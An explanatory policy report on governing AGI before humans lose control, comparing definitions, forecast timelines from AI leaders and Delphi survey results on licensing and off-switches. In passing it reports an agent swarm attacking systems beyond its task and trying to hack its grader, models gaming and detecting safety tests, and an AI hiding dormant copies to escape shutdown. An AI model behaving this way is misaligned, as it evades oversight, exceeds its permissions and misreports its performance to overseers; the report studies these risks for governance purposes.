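# Governing artificial general intelligence before control is lost: the proposals and the time they assume

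## What do AGI and loss of control mean, and why would there be a deadline?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers, campaigners, diplomats and the heads of AI companies have proposed rules for it. In May 2025, an expert panel working for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly asked for a special Assembly session, a global observatory and a certification system. It also asked the UN to consider a convention and an agency. The Millennium Project, a futures-research network headed by the panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, set out these requests in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI,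 a leading AI company, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each step up.

Most proposals for governing AGI rest on the worry that people may at some point lose the ability to control AI systems, and that any rule taking effect afterwards would come too late to help. People disagree about how much time that leaves, and part of the disagreement is over what terms like "AGI" and "loss of control" mean.

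### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does a limited job, such as diagnosing cancer or driving a car, to use Glenn's examples from the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A narrow system can still be very good at its job. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go but could do nothing else. Morris and colleagues therefore rate AI systems on breadth and skill separately, in a scale that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises. On their scale, a general system is "competent" if it does as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A forecast of "AGI" could refer to any of these levels.

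*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by ability alone. An AI qualifies if its mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using tests adapted from ones designed for people. Each area counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The score does not depend on whether a system acts on its own initiative, rewrites itself or obeys anyone.

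The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) defines AGI differently, as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems, about as well as people or better. A system that passed all of Hendrycks's tests but could not edit its own code would be AGI by his definition but not by the Project's. The Project has not kept to this definition. The UN panel under Glenn defined AGI by ability alone, as does the Project's current page, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides from May 2026, Glenn (2026) splits AGI into stages. Early AGI equals people at diverse cognitive tasks, and some say it already exists. "Mid" AGI rewrites its own code and improves itself, and he thinks it could be two to five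 years away. What the Project called AGI in 2023 is close to what Glenn now calls mid AGI, so the dates given for AGI in the two periods do not refer to the same thing.

OpenAI uses a third, economic definition of AGI, "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (Kagi News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said its GPT-6 Astra model met this definition. If the claim is correct, AGI has already arrived by OpenAI's definition, and anyone who says it is five years away is using a different one.

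The term "superintelligence" has the same problem, more acutely. Hendrycks and colleagues, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use it for an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition leaves open whether anybody controls such a system. In 2023 the Millennium Project instead defined superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and sets its own purposes without human understanding, awareness or control. A date for superintelligence in this sense is also a date for loss of control, without any argument that greater intelligence leads to it. Altman and Brockman's proposal needs the first meaning, because a superintelligence under safeguards is a contradiction under the Project's definition.

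The Project's wording also changes the purpose of rules. Glenn likens narrow AI to young children, AGI to teenagers and superintelligence to an adult whose parents no longer have control. In this analogy, rules shape the character of an AI that humans will eventually lose control of regardless. People who want to stay in control, or to stop short of superintelligence altogether, want rules for a different purpose and may need them by a different date.

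How quickly superintelligence would follow AGI is unknown. The Millennium Project, in a submission to the UN, said it might follow almost immediately, after years, or never. The main argument for a short gap is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. If one generation takes 12 months to build and each generation builds its successor in half the time, the intervals are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many generations follow. But if each generation is also twice as hard to build as the last, every interval stays at 12 months and the pace does not increase. The disagreement is largely about whether AI would speed up research faster than the research gets harder. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that AI was speeding up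 research and might create a runaway loop. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a system that can do all AI research without human input as separate from AGI, and it could come before or after AGI.

### What it would mean to lose control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a looser test: humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under that test, a loss lasting only a few days could qualify. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is looser still. The first qualifying behaviour it lists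 is an AI system acting contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, happens all the time.

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sorted 12 scenarios from the literature into three bands, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The bands matter for timing because people can repair the system and write the missing rule after a deviation. A late rule is worthless only if the loss is permanent. Permanent loss need not mean extinction. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) also includes futures in which humanity survives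 but stays on the margins indefinitely.

People could lose control of AI suddenly if a capable system worked against those overseeing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this could happen only if the system had the abilities to undermine control, it tended to use them that way, and someone had deployed it where it had the access to do so.

People could also lose control gradually without any AI system being hostile. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe economies, cultures and states that come to depend less and less on human participation and so drift away from what people want. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, AI far below superintelligence can already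 reduce people's control, even if it only causes disruption. This is a useful corrective to a fixation on AGI, but the concept is too broad to mark a deadline, because by the same account people have been losing control in this sense for a long time. Accidental loss of control can also be fast. Gruetzemacher's examples include groups of AI agents that compete for energy or money faster than anyone can intervene.

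Misuse differs from loss of control because someone still controls the AI system, as when a terrorist uses one to design a pathogen. The two overlap when a person deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this possibility seriously but does not say how many people would want to do it.

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer keep or regain control. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that forecasts should focus on this moment rather than the day AI systems take power, and that it could come much earlier. In three of his cases, it comes before any AI system has taken power. In one, a superhuman AI system is close to release, nobody knows how to make it safe, and rivals are about to build their own. In another, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much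 money that politicians cannot slow them down. In a third, tools of persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that warnings are ignored. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return for a particular group, people who work to reduce AI risk, as the day they lose their influence. A research group might reach that day years before a head of government does.

### The argument for a deadline

With the terms in place, the case for acting early is short:

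1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. Methods for controlling them lag behind.
3. Some failures of control cannot be reversed.
4. Rules take a long time to draft, agree and enforce.
5. So work on the rules must start well before the failures they should prevent.

The Millennium Project made an early version of this argument in 2023. It wrote that without international rules in place before AGI, a superintelligence could emerge "not to our liking", and that governance should be explored now because AGI might be less than ten years away. By November 2025 Glenn was calling loss of control "inevitable" without regulation. The argument holds without so strong a claim, because even a modest chance of permanent failure would make delay dangerous.

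Hardly anyone disputes that AI capabilities are rising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled every seven months since 2019. People disagree about how far and how fast capabilities will rise. The questions that test this premise are how much time different authors think is left, what experts say when asked systematically, and how scenarios and trend models arrive at their dates.

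Decent evidence supports a limited version of the claim that control lags behind. UN News (2026) reported in July that the UN's scientific panel on AI found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that models find loopholes in safety tests and can often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. The evidence that such problems could lead to an actual loss of control is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades the existing experiments on whether they measure what they are supposed to and whether the results carry over to the real world. It finds "weak plausibility", but warns that this reflects an immature science of testing and does not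 show that the risk is low. Poor tests make it harder to prove either danger or safety.

The case for a deadline depends mostly on the premise that losing control would be irreversible. If people could undo every failure, they could govern AI as they came to govern cars and aircraft, by learning from accidents, and there would be no deadline in the strict sense. Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control, so the premise rests on reasoning about what a capable system could do. It might, for example, leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and return once the emergency measures end. Gruetzemacher, who raises that possibility, also argues that physical off-switches for energy infrastructure that only people can operate, and similar engineering, might make some "impossible" recoveries possible, though very costly. How irreversible a failure is would then depend partly on what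 people build beforehand. Asking whether there is a point of no return, and whether it is near, tests both this premise and the one about lagging control.

Rules take time to put in place, but it is less clear how much time, and whether they can be ready before anyone needs them.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is worth acting on only if the rules would work, and people who write rules early know less about what they are regulating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes policymakers as preparing for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain. The case for acting therefore depends largely on what one country can require of developers, what an international institution or a treaty to halt superintelligence would do, whether slower development would provide useful time, and whether rival states would comply.

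### Four different dates

Discussions of "how long we have" tend to run together four dates.

| Date | What it marks |
|---|---|
| Arrival of AGI | An AI system meets somebody's definition of AGI |
| Arrival of a dangerous capability | An AI system can do one particular harmful thing, such as attack a power grid |
| Point of no return | People can no longer keep or regain control |
| Last date for a given policy | The latest start from which that policy could still work |

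There are already signs that the first two may not arrive together. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI that can create a pandemic pathogen and AI that can wage cyberwar may each arrive before or after AGI. In August 2026, a few weeks before its announcement about AGI, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its AI systems had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework. Bilge (2026) drew attention to this in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI. Neither announcement shows whether a point of no return is close.

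An invented example shows how wide the gaps can be. In 2029 an otherwise unremarkable AI system becomes able to break into the controls of power grids. By 2032 AI companies have let AI agents run their data centres and design their own successors. The agents pursue a goal that nobody intended, and the companies no longer have staff who could run the centres without them. Nothing visibly goes wrong that year. In 2035 a system passes every test of AGI, and newspapers announce that AGI has arrived.

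If a law requiring companies to keep human crews able to shut down their data centres takes three years from first draft to working inspectors, work on it has to start in 2029 for it to be in force by 2032. A minister who trusts an accurate forecast of AGI in 2035 and counts back three years starts in 2032 and finishes in 2035, three years too late. The same law does nothing against the grid attacks that become possible in 2029. A rule on grid security might have helped, but if it took two years to put in place, work on it had to start by 2027.

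## How much time do different authors think is left?

Published estimates of the time left range from six months to ten years. The figures in the table come from Jerome Glenn, who chaired the UN panel on AGI; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to ban superintelligence. Their estimates are personal judgments, unlike the dates in the scenario *AI 2027*, which came from trend models.

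| Author | Date of statement | Length | What happens at its end | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn | 2024 | 3–5 years | AGI arrives | Probably the opinions of AI developers and other experts |
| MIRI | 2025 | None given | Somebody builds an AI able to destroy humanity | Nobody can tell how close such a system is |
| Glenn | November 2025 | "Possibly" 5–10 years | Humanity faces an intelligence greater than its own | Personal judgment |
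| Amodei | January 2026 | As little as 1–2 years, perhaps far longer | "Powerful AI" arrives | Steady gains from more computing power and training |
| Amodei | September 2026 | 6–12 months | A swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet | Faster progress and one serious incident |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | About 2 years | A serious security incident, unless safety standards rise | Personal judgment |
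| Hassabis | October 2026 | 2–3 years | AGI arrives | Personal judgment, after recent progress |
| Legg | November 2026 | 13 months (to the end of 2027) | 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" has arrived | Provisional personal estimate |

The estimates are hard to compare directly because they count from different dates. Three years from 2024 and twelve months from September 2026 both end in 2027. The estimates also count toward different events, which explains most of the apparent disagreement.

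### Windows that end with AGI

In 2024 Glenn estimated that AGI was three to five years away, or 2027 to 2029. His Millennium Project has collected the views of 55 AGI experts, including Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and his estimate probably reflects what such people were saying. His January 2026 essay on how societies can adapt to AI also uses an industry estimate. It cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said in 2025 that a "San Francisco Consensus" expected AGI within three to five years (Glenn, 2026).

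Whether Glenn's own date has moved depends on what he meant by AGI in 2024. If he meant a system that can edit its own code, as the Millennium Project did in 2023, the comparable estimate is now the one he gave in May 2026 for "mid" AGI. He put that two to five years away, in 2028 to 2031, which is a year or two later than his earlier date. If he meant a system that equals people at diverse cognitive tasks, some people would say it has already arrived, earlier than he predicted.

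Amodei (2026) wrote in January that "powerful AI", his preferred term, could be as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His main reason for thinking it could arrive that soon is the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems get predictably better at almost every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. The laws do not predict when those skills will reach the level he describes, which may be why his range has no upper end.

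Amodei's predicted dates have not changed. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A year later he worded the milestone differently and wrote that it was one to two years away. Both ranges run from January 2027 to January 2028, though the match may be partly luck.

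Hassabis has changed his estimate more, and less consistently. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reported in May that Hassabis said human-level AI could be a few years away. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 traces his 2026 statements in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

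The June window ran from June 2029 to June 2031, and the October window runs from October 2028 to October 2029. In four months, the start moved eight months earlier and the end twenty months earlier. He did change his mind, but by less than the headlines suggested, because the new window lies entirely inside the old one once the "give or take one" is counted. Kanchwala adds that other outlets attribute longer windows to him from earlier in the year, so exactly how his estimate changed is disputed.

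It is less clear why Hassabis shortened his estimate. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. 澎湃新闻 links the shorter estimate partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, which reported in February that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest protein–ligand problems. That is impressive, but it is narrow AI, and it is weak evidence of progress on the general abilities by which Hassabis defines AGI. One of the missing abilities is continual learning, which means acquiring knowledge after training ends. Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that this problem "has not been cracked yet". Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on a similar ability. An estimate of two to three years therefore assumes that somebody solves continual learning fairly soon, or that it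 matters less than Hassabis has suggested.

He and Legg made that assumption openly in September, when they launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with James Manyika of Google. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they concede in their launch essay that current systems fail at some basic tasks, but write, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". In the same month, OpenAI said its latest model met the company's own definition of AGI. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

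On 25 November, Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines this as an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. His date has barely moved in fifteen years, but putting 65% on the next thirteen months is a much bolder claim than a distribution spread over decades.

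Legg and Hassabis co-founded the same laboratory and spoke a month apart, but Legg's forecast range ends about ten months before Hassabis's begins, mostly because they define AGI differently. Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Typical people cannot do that. Both forecasts could be right, because a system could meet Legg's definition in 2027 and Hassabis's in 2029.

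| Author | Stated | Milestone | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenn | 2024 | AGI | 2027–2029 |
| Schmidt | 2025 | AGI | 2028–2030 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | From 2027 or early 2028, perhaps much later |
| Glenn | May 2026 | AGI that rewrites its own code | 2028–2031 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full human range | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 (65%) |

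Every forecast window for AGI overlaps the years 2027 to 2031. The one disagreement left after the conversion is between Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei's milestone is at least as demanding as Hassabis's, yet Amodei thinks it could come in 2027, more than a year before the earliest date Hassabis gives. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Amodei is giving the earliest plausible date and Hassabis the range he expects.

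The agreement among the table's six rows is weaker evidence than it may seem, partly because the estimates are not all independent. Hassabis and Legg have worked together for years, and Glenn quotes Schmidt, who was describing a consensus in one city. Kanchwala also points out that people can agree on a number and all be wrong. The table also leaves out anyone who regards AI as a normal technology that will take decades to spread.

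### Windows that end with a dangerous capability

The shortest window is for a large cyberattack rather than for AGI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that obeys one controller and survives attempts to remove it. Counting from September 2026, that means between March and September 2027. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI gets more powerful without better safeguards.

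Amodei gives two reasons. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader", the program that was scoring its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. Amodei argues that a swarm with the same inclinations and greater skill could have caused a catastrophe, and that this skill is growing quickly.

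The inference has a gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's abilities, its tendencies and the access it has. The incident is evidence about tendency, and the speed of progress is evidence about ability. For a swarm to capture the internet, developers would also have to leave the tendency uncorrected as the ability grew, and somebody would have to give the swarm enough access. Amodei assumes the first condition when he supposes "a similar level of *misalignment*". He says similar but milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that one company's error explains everything. He is worried about what a swarm could be capable of by a certain date, but he does not say how likely it is to capture the internet.

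*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) blurred this in its news coverage by summarising the essay as a warning that rogue swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Musk quickly backed Amodei's call, with Altman endorsing the need to "pace the frontier", but neither gave a date of his own. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the essay made a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Anthropic might indeed gain from rules that slow its rivals, which is a good reason to look for support beyond Amodei's word. He does link to an investigation of the incident by METR, an independent evaluator, but there is much less to check behind the figure of 6 to 12 months.

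Hassabis also warned in October, at a summit in Dublin, that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raised safety standards, according to a report that Kanchwala cites. His window is longer than Amodei's and the event is vaguer, but the two warnings are compatible, since a botnet in 2027 would also be a serious security incident before the end of 2028.

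### Windows that end with the loss of control

Glenn gives the longest window in the table. In November 2025 he wrote for the Club of Rome that humanity would face an intelligence greater than itself, "possibly within five to ten years", which means 2030 to 2035. This is probably an estimate for a different event than the one he placed three to five years away in 2024. The phrase "greater than itself" best fits superintelligence, which Glenn thinks is likely to outdo all of humanity combined and defines as beyond human control. On that reading, his five to ten years lead up to a point of no return, with AGI coming some years earlier. The article is unclear on this point, and if the phrase means AGI, Glenn has pushed his AGI estimate back by several years.

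He has also varied in how sure he is that control will be lost. In November 2025 he called the loss "inevitable" without regulation, but in the January 2026 essay, which reuses an earlier article from the journal *Horizons*, he called it only "possible".

MIRI defines its end point more precisely and gives no date for it. MIRI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It*. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". MIRI's superintelligence is in practice the point of no return, because if such a system used that ability, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

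The windows differ by a factor of twenty, but Amodei's six months are for a botnet and Glenn's ten years are for an intelligence beyond human control, so one person could consistently believe both. The botnet might be what Stix and colleagues call a "bounded" loss of control, enormously expensive but still repairable, with permanent loss of control several years further off. Glenn and Amodei may well disagree about permanent loss of control, but their published windows don't show it because each covers only one of the two events.

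### When would policy have to start?

Differences over when to act are harder to explain away, because they depend on how much people expect to learn by waiting.

In the January essay, Glenn writes that national licensing systems and a UN agency "have to be in place before AGI is released on the Internet". On Schmidt's dates, they would have to be in force by some time between 2028 and 2030. Glenn doubts that companies will slow down voluntarily, because each may think itself more responsible than its rivals and so feel a moral duty to reach AGI first. If they all reason that way, they all speed up and cut corners. He concludes that work must begin today. That conclusion depends more on how long institutions take to build than on the exact year AGI arrives, so it would still hold if Schmidt's forecast were moderately wrong.

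MIRI also argues for acting now, and its reason is the uncertainty about how much time is left. Its draft treaty would forbid activities that move materially towards superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares consider having governments take smaller steps and keep the option of a shutdown for later. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and are not confident that it will get much clearer before it is too late.

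Underestimating the time left could also do great harm. If superintelligence is thirty years away, stopping now could mean losing decades of medical and economic progress. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, made a similar argument for restraint in regulation in January. He wrote that regulation often backfires and that much stronger action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He wanted limited rules for now, while people found out whether the evidence supported more.

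Eight months later, Amodei thought that it did. His change of position is a small test of MIRI's claim that the situation will stay unclear until the end, and the result is mixed. A specific warning came and changed the mind of someone who could act on it, which counts against the claim. But by his own estimate, it came only 6 to 12 months before a possible catastrophe, which leaves very little time to write a law.

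Amodei now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time making AI systems behave as intended. He would like this delay but gives no date for those levels, so it cannot be added to the 6 to 12 months to produce a new deadline. He calls the 2023 proposals to pause AI premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In his view, the period when such measures are useful began only recently.

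Hassabis's position is the least clear. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and that lawmakers should not rush before people understand the technology. The Dublin warning came at almost the same time, and Kanchwala finds the two hard to reconcile. Perhaps he wants technical standards first and laws later. But if AGI is two to three years away, waiting for understanding could last for the whole period in which a law would help, and he does not say how much understanding would be enough.

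### Which of these can anyone check?

Only Legg attaches a probability to his window, which lets planners estimate whether a rule would arrive in time. If a rule works only when it is in force before Minimal AGI, and it cannot take effect until the end of 2027, then by Legg's estimate it has about a 35% chance of being on time. The probability also makes his forecast easier to check. If no system meets his definition by the end of 2027, that will count against the forecast, although one miss at 65% would not discredit him.

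Hassabis gives a range without a probability, so it is unclear whether 2031 would surprise him. Amodei says only what "could" happen in his two windows. If nothing happened in September 2027, that would not refute the later window, because a swarm might have had the ability and never used it.

Other phrases sound like deadlines but contain no estimate. Glenn says that humanity is in a "final countdown" but does not say how much time is left. In the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, Hassabis speaks of a "precious window before AGI arrives", and the DeepMind Institute introduces itself with the words "As we near AGI". These phrases may be sincere and may be right, but a legislator cannot use them to judge whether a three-year project is worth starting.

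Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, offers some evidence on how far to trust predictions by people like these. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares earlier predictions with what AI did over 18 months. Nearly everyone, including AI researchers and Todd himself, had expected slower progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Company leaders were mostly the exception. They were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

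That correction widens Amodei's 6 to 12 months to between six months and three years, or March 2027 to September 2029. It widens Hassabis's two to three years to between two and nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. The second calculation applies the rule well beyond the 18 months on which Todd tested it, so I would not put much weight on the later date. The earlier date stays the same in both cases, and a government that wants its rules ready in time has to plan around it.

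## What do experts say when they are asked systematically?

In expert elicitation, organisers put the same questions to many specialists and count all the answers, whereas Amodei, Hassabis and the others chose when to speak and which event to put a date on. In 2023 Glenn's Millennium Project used a form of elicitation called a real-time Delphi to ask participants which rules for AGI they wanted, but not how much time was left. Surveys that did ask for dates give medians from 2030 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from who answered and how the organisers worded the question.

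### How a Delphi survey works

Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, invented the Delphi method in the 1950s for a military problem. According to OTexts' *The Delphi method*, its key assumption is that groups generally forecast more accurately than individuals. A facilitator runs it in steps:

1. The facilitator assembles a panel of experts.
2. Each expert answers the same questions alone and gives reasons.
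3. The facilitator summarises the answers and reasons, without names, and sends the summary to everyone.
4. Each expert answers again, and may keep or change the first answer.
5. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle or the planned rounds are over, then combines the final answers.

Suppose five experts estimate how many years a treaty on AGI would take, and answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20. The expert who answered 20 explains that several large countries need a parliamentary vote to ratify a treaty. The others had forgotten this, and in the second round the answers are 6, 7, 8, 8 and 15. The median rises from 5 to 8 because one expert shared useful information, without having to win an argument in a meeting.

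Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, say that the anonymous rounds of a Delphi let experts learn from each other with less pressure to conform or defer to status, and let those who differ only because they misread a definition correct themselves. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, list forced consensus and reliance on a single expert as common causes of bad judgments. A Delphi reduces both problems, but it cannot supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has.

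In a real-time Delphi, the questionnaire stays online until a deadline instead of running in rounds, and participants can return as often as they like to read the other comments and edit their own. This is quicker, but someone who answers on the first day and never returns has seen almost nothing of what others think, while someone who answers on the last day may have read everything.

### The Millennium Project's 55 prominent figures

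In Phase 1 of its study, the Millennium Project drew up 22 questions about how AGI might arise and how to govern it. It invited 55 prominent figures from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia to answer whichever they preferred. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, paid for the work.

To gather the views of 55 experts on 22 questions, the Project interviewed some of them, received written replies from others, and took the views of the rest from statements they had already made online. The Project lists names and job titles with the answers to the opening question, but not how it obtained each answer. Phase 1 is therefore a collection of opinions, and counting how many people held each one would mean little.

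Opinions on timing differed widely. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, thought human-level AGI might take just a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 20 years or less and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell of Berkeley expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to arrive, and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI.

Many experts also thought that governments should not regulate the development of AGI, only who controls it and what they use it for. Sirkka Heinonen and Paula Pättikangas highlighted this view when they presented the results of the Millennium Project at a Finnish research centre in September 2023. Their audience found it alarming and remarked that the experts selected were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the US or China.

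### What the wider survey asked for

For Phase 2, the Millennium Project wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats, ethicists and futurists as well as AI experts. The real-time Delphi ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. However, it also reports that 113 did not answer, which would leave 225, and the Project's *Future AI* (2026) gives 335 participants.

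The respondents wanted duties at three levels, which the Project turned into recommendations:

- **Developers** would have to prove that an AGI was safe and aligned with recognised values before they got a licence. They would build in software that pauses the system when it does something unexpected, and the AGI could not operate its own power switch without an agreed procedure. It could copy itself only under human supervision.
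- **Governments** would issue licences on the basis of independent audits, arrange unannounced inspections and write liability laws. They would also be able to cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.
- **The UN** would set up an agency to certify the national licensing procedures, watch for early signs of superintelligence and deter arms races.

Participants rated each proposed requirement on a scale up to 10, and the Project reported the share who gave it a 9 or 10. That share was 70% for an off switch that both people and automatic systems could use if an AGI broke its operating rules. Three other requirements scored slightly higher: a rule that an AGI must not disable the human-controlled switch or prevent people from intervening (75%), a rule that it must identify itself as AI (74%), and a ban on unauthorised operation or changes (73%).

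Fewer participants gave a score of 9 or higher to the means of enforcing such rules. The share was 57% for proof of safety before certification, 47% for unannounced inspections, 38% for control over the chips and electricity of repeat offenders, and 29% for continuous auditing through software inside the AGI. Only 41% scored human supervision of self-improvement and self-replication that high, although an AI that improves itself is the main reason to expect superintelligence soon after AGI. A lower score does not necessarily mean opposition.

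The fact that the Project recommends a measure is therefore weak evidence that experts support it. Its list includes continuous auditing, which 29% rated 9 or 10, and learning from the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, which 28% rated that highly.

The 70% for an off switch does not show that one would work, either. Participants commented that switching off an AGI could be destructive and that an attacker might use the switch. One suggested shutting down separate modules instead. Another wrote that "provable AGI seems like a fantasy", which is a serious problem for a licence that depends on proof.

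The Project also asked what a UN agency should require without asking whether there should be one. A participant who trusted private competition more than public regulation could say so only through low scores or in the comments, as one did.

### Five models and a weak ranking

The Project also asked how effective five models of global governance would be. Its published percentages add the rounded figures for "very high" and "high", so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the counts.

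| Model | Published rating | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, helped by narrow AI systems | 51% | 90 of 179 (50.3%) | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency in the lead, with other international bodies taking some functions | 47% | 85 of 184 (46.2%) | 24% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% | 84 of 187 (44.9%) | 25% |
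| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 75 of 180 (41.7%) | 36% |
| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and one for AGI | 41% | 78 of 190 (41.1%) | 26% |

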